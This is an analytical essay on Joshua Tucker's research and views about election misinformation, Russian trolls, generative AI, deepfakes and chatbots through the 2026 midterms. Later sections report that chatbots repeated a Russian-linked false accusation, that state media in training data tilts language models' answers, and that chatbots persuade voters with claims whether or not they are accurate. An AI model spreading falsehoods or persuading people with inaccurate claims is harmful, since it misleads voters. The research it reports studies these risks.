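When the troll study came out in 2023, the journalist Glenn Greenwald cited it to support his view that concern about Russian interference was a deranged conspiracy theory. Tucker told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that the research showed no such thing. He called foreign interference a national security threat "whether it's effective or not". He also worried that years of talk about Russia swinging the 2016 election had made it easier for Trump's supporters to believe that someone had stolen the next one, though he admitted that this was speculation.

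Tucker was much more alarmed about election denial at home. *Big Tech Must Step Up Now to Fight Misinformation in the Midterms* (2022), an op-ed he co-wrote for The Hill, noted that more than 100 candidates had embraced Trump's false claims about the 2020 election while Facebook had cut its election-integrity staff from 300 to 60. It called on platforms to strengthen their safeguards and disrupt groups that organize violence, because "content in small, closed groups can cause outsized harm". This is consistent with his scepticism about the trolls, since a few thousand people can storm a building whatever the average voter thinks. But the evidence is of a different kind, because the op-ed points to groups that grew quickly on Facebook and helped coordinate the attack on the Capitol, and no experiment can show what would have happened without them.

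In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating whether platforms had unfairly restricted users because of what they said or whom they associated with. Jackson (2025) collected researchers' answers in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. Tucker and Zeve Sanderson, replying for Tucker's center, CSMaP, wrote that platforms do moderate conservatives' posts more often, but that most research suggests this is because conservatives share more misinformation. For people who distrust that research because they think fact-checkers are biased, they offered evidence from X's Community Notes, which looks for agreement among users with different views and also flags conservatives' posts more often. The reply defends the platforms against a charge of bias but doesn't address how much harm the posts do.

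Tucker agrees with Altay and Mercier that most people's politics are too settled for a few false posts to change them, but he wants more action than they do. Altay and Mercier have argued that building trust in reliable news would achieve more than reducing the small amount of misinformation people see. Tucker wants platforms to act against election lies and extremist groups, and governments to resist foreign interference even when it fails.

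Ecker, Lewandowsky and others who warn of harm could accept almost every estimate above and still object. The experiments remove a source of misinformation for a few weeks, after people have had years to absorb its claims. They also compare people in the same country, who hear the same politicians and watch much the same television. If false claims of fraud lowered trust in elections equally among people who stayed on Facebook and people who left it, the experiment would find no effect.

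## How does he apply this evidence to generative AI?

In a July 2023 op-ed for The Hill, *AI could create a disinformation nightmare in the 2024 election*, Tucker explained why generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) worried him. People have always told political lies, he wrote, but spreading them used to take a printing press or a broadcaster. Social media removed most of that expense, but someone still had to write the fake story or doctor the photograph. AI can now do that work, and he thought the combination of social media and AI "should have everyone concerned".

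He expected fake images to be easier to deal with than fake text. If AI tools put a watermark or hidden data in every picture they make, platforms can label the pictures automatically without anyone having to judge what is true. Text loses the mark when someone copies and pastes it, so platforms would have to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes and could lead to accusations of bias.

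Six months later, in his Brookings essay with Zeve Sanderson and Solomon Messing, he sounded calmer. They described two camps, one expecting AI to flood the 2024 elections with misinformation and the other expecting more misinformation but little effect, and said both might be right. They argued that society had probably overestimated online misinformation before and could do the same with AI. But AI might also change how misinformation works, in which case the old null results would be a poor guide.

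This looks like a change of emphasis more than a change of mind. In the op-ed, Tucker writes about the cost of making and spreading falsehoods but doesn't predict that AI fakes will change votes. He had also co-written the study of Russian trolls, which came out earlier in 2023, so he already knew how hard it was to find an effect, though he didn't mention it. Someone who read only the op-ed would be much more worried than someone who read only the essay.

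### More lottery tickets

The essay's first reason for concern is volume. Most false stories reach hardly anyone, but a few "win the lottery" and spread widely. AI lets people produce more false stories, each of which is another lottery ticket. Tucker and his co-authors call the math "brutally simple", since anyone who buys enough tickets will eventually win.

If each story has a chance *p* of breaking through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* stories does so is

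1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a thousand stories give about a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, and ten thousand give about 63 percent. But AI doesn't give people ten times as much time to read. If the extra stories compete for the same attention, so that each one's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, ten thousand stories give about a 10 percent chance again.

The chance of a first breakthrough may also be the wrong thing to calculate, because false stories were already breaking through in 2016. With 100,000 stories in circulation at the original odds, at least one breakthrough is practically certain and about ten are likely, so adding more stories can hardly raise the chance of getting one. It could raise the number of breakthroughs, but only if people have attention to spare, and each story would still have to change someone's mind.

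Tucker and his co-authors also suggest that AI could make each piece of misinformation more persuasive. Foreign propaganda used to be full of grammatical mistakes, and convincing video was hard to make in quantity. They say it is intuitive that AI will make misinformation more pervasive and more persuasive, but that both claims need rigorous testing.

Critics of the alarm were less willing to wait for the tests. *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They grant that AI makes content cheap to produce, but point out that campaigns already have plenty of content and still struggle to reach people, let alone persuade them. Spending on the 2024 US elections exceeded $15 billion, yet one analysis of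 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on general-election votes. On this view, voters' party loyalties and social identities matter far more than the tool used to make a message.

### What 2024 showed

The predicted catastrophe from generative AI didn't happen. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn’t* describes fake audio about election rigging that went viral days before Slovakia's 2023 vote. Similar fakes appeared many times in 2024, but it is unclear whether any had a real effect.

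The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. (A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something that didn't happen.) One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making the same fake without AI, using an actor or a video editor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Someone made the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not". In one US count, such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-made ones.

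They conclude that the bottleneck is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. They also think demand matters more than supply, because people who fall for a fake usually already agreed with its message and don't need it to be well made.

This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for any particular fake in the collection, but weaker evidence about volume. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one video, but at $300 each, 10,000 videos would cost $3 million. So the critics can't quite answer Tucker's point about lottery tickets with the cost argument, and have to rely on limited attention instead.

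The collection also contains only cases that somebody noticed. Tucker's center had the same difficulty when it helped build an archive of political AI content with an association of political consultants. According to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, the archive's builders found just 71 examples, while platforms were increasingly cutting researchers off from their data. The low count could mean that campaigns rarely used AI, or that researchers could see very little of how campaigns used it.

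### Feeds that ignore who your friends are

The second mechanism in the 2024 essay concerns how stories spread and has little to do with making fakes. On Facebook and Twitter, people traditionally saw what their friends and the accounts they followed had shared. People mostly follow others like themselves, so false stories tended to reach those who already agreed with them. This is one of Tucker's main explanations for why the Russian trolls had no visible effect.

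TikTok's main feed, by contrast, recommends videos from strangers, and older platforms have been copying it. A fabricated video could therefore reach people with no strong political loyalties, whom a partisan network would not have reached. TikTok's users are also younger, and the essay mentions research in which young people were more likely to believe misinformation.

If this is right, it weakens the case for extrapolating from 2016. But Tucker's team had found that on Twitter, the people likely to believe false stories were more often at the ideological extremes. A feed that shows the same story to moderates might reach many who find it silly. Whether the wider reach outweighs this disbelief would depend on how many of the newly reached people believe what they see, and the essay has no data on that.

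### Lost trust and the liar's dividend

The third mechanism can operate even if no fake succeeds. The essay cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans believed AI misinformation would affect who won the 2024 presidential election, although there was no evidence yet that it would. Tucker and his co-authors worry that such beliefs erode trust in news and elections, and they hold media coverage partly responsible. The critics Simon and Altay make much the same complaint about alarmist talk. The complaint is slightly awkward for Tucker, whose op-ed had run under a headline about a "disinformation nightmare".

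Widespread fear of fakes also creates a "liar's dividend", the advantage of being able to dismiss true evidence as fake. People charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol had already suggested in court that video evidence against them might be AI-made. The essay describes a hypothetical 2024 candidate, caught on a live microphone, doing the same. Something similar happened. Tucker told the fact-checking site Snopes in October 2026 that "Trump didn't like the size of the crowds, so he just called it deepfakes". That remark is in CSMAP's *In the Media*, a list of news stories that quote his center's researchers. By then Snopes was having to confirm that a video of the Israeli prime minister was real.

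The liar's dividend has experimental support. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found across several studies that politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal was fake. This worked for politicians of different parties, but less well against video than against written reports, perhaps because people still trusted video more. If so, the dividend should grow as fake video improves. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject most of the alarm about AI and elections, also count the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers.

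### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI and that state laws vary. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that by later that month the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 such ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The article adds that the project thought its total was "almost certainly" too low.

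That is a rise of more than 2,700 times. The figures cover ads made with AI, many of them jokes or obvious caricatures. They don't support the claim that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds", which Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, makes when introducing the rise. The $137 million is also less than 1 percent of what Americans spent on the whole 2024 election.

Some cases are hard to classify. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes an ad by Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. It showed a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivering remarks Talarico had really made, but with some wording altered and some context missing. The ad would count under a definition that includes misleading content but not under one limited to wholly invented stories.

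In November that year, Tucker told the news agency AFP that fear of deepfakes had been around for a while but their arrival "always seemed like it was just around the corner". He also expected people to use AI video both to deceive and to attract attention, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the AFP story, *Jensen Huang, meet Bollywood. AI parody clips of Nvidia ex-boss spark titters* (2026). Later that month, he said that a politician who posts a clip of himself flying in a cape doesn't expect anyone to believe he can fly. In the AFP story, Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit, warned that obvious fakes can still do damage because the unpleasant associations they create are hard to shake.

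Tucker thinks deception can be wrong even when it doesn't work. In July he told Newsday, for a story about a candidate's AI videos, that trying to obscure the facts about candidates undermines "some of the normative basis of democracy". He takes the same view of Russian interference. This is a fair position, but no measurement of deception's effects could count against it, so it is best considered separately from his claims about what misinformation does.

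### Chatbots and the blind spot

One case from the same Texas race fits neither Tucker's 2023 analysis nor Kapoor and Narayanan's. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video probably made with AI falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

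Jessica Brandt tells the story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and concludes that AI has become a way to distribute falsehoods as well as make them. Tucker's 2023 claim that social media platforms would remain the channel through which misinformation spreads, whoever or whatever produced it, now looks incomplete. Brandt blames a "data void", when no reliable source has yet written about a new claim. Tucker's team had found a similar weakness in web searches, where odd phrases from false articles led people to unreliable sites. It isn't known how many people asked the chatbots about Talarico, or believed the answer.

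Outside researchers would find that hard to discover. Tucker told Newsweek in September 2026 that there will be "an enormous blind spot" about how people use these models, because nearly all conversations with chatbots are private. His teams could count Russian posts on Twitter because the posts were public, but they can't do that with chatbot answers, which may differ for every user. Yet chatbots are now a common source of information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they used them to search for information. In a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, 14 percent of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

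### What state media does to chatbots' answers

One way around the blind spot is to question the chatbots directly and examine their training data, the huge body of text from which the underlying language models learn. Tucker and six co-authors did this in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. They asked whether governments that control their media also influence chatbots through that data. The paper combines six studies, five of them about China.

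They began with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with those articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection. That is 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording had reached the collection through other websites.

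Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so the team tested whether the models had memorized text from state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those outlets. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests the text was in their training data.

To test cause and effect, the researchers took an open model, Llama 2, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic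 country.

The team then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in, and picked the answer more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that weren't about China. Other commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese, including on questions that real users had asked, although an AI model judged those answers.

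The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in the local language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Messing has since rerun the main tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tilt, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also reproduced more of the state media phrases. The problem may be worse in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

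Waight and colleagues admit that each study's results have other possible explanations, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one that wasn't trained on state media. The experiment with Llama shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of GPT's tilt it explains. They also didn't test whether the answers changed any reader's mind. They believe the influence has been unintentional so far, and worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose.

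A favourable answer about Xi Jinping needn't contain a false statement, so much of this isn't misinformation in the narrow sense. But it is hard to reconcile with the reassuring 2016 evidence that exposure was concentrated among a few people. Bias in a model's answers can reach anyone who asks about politics in that language, and users can't see that a government's press office is behind it.

### Do minds really rarely change?

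Tucker argued for calm in 2024 partly on the grounds that most voters have made up their minds. Recent experiments with chatbots give some reason to doubt this. Bailey and Torres (2025) summarize two large experiments in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In the first, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot instructed to favour Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

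The second experiment involved nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and more than 700 political topics. Chatbots persuaded people most when they packed their answers with factual claims, and this worked whether or not the claims were accurate.

These results don't refute Tucker. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 50 means indifference still votes for Trump, so preferences can shift while nearly every vote stays the same. The researchers also assigned people to the conversations, and few committed Trump supporters would choose to spend six minutes with a Harris chatbot. If 5 percent of the electorate did so and each person moved 3.9 points, the average across all voters would move by about 0.2 points.

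But the experiments weaken the inference from ads and social media posts to AI in general. Simon and Altay's evidence is mostly about messages that people glance at or ignore, and they published it before these experiments came out. A chatbot can answer each of a voter's objections in turn. If the slant is in an assistant that people already use every day, no one has to draw them to a campaign's website. And undecided voters, whom the Russian trolls mostly missed, may well ask a chatbot about the candidates because they are undecided.
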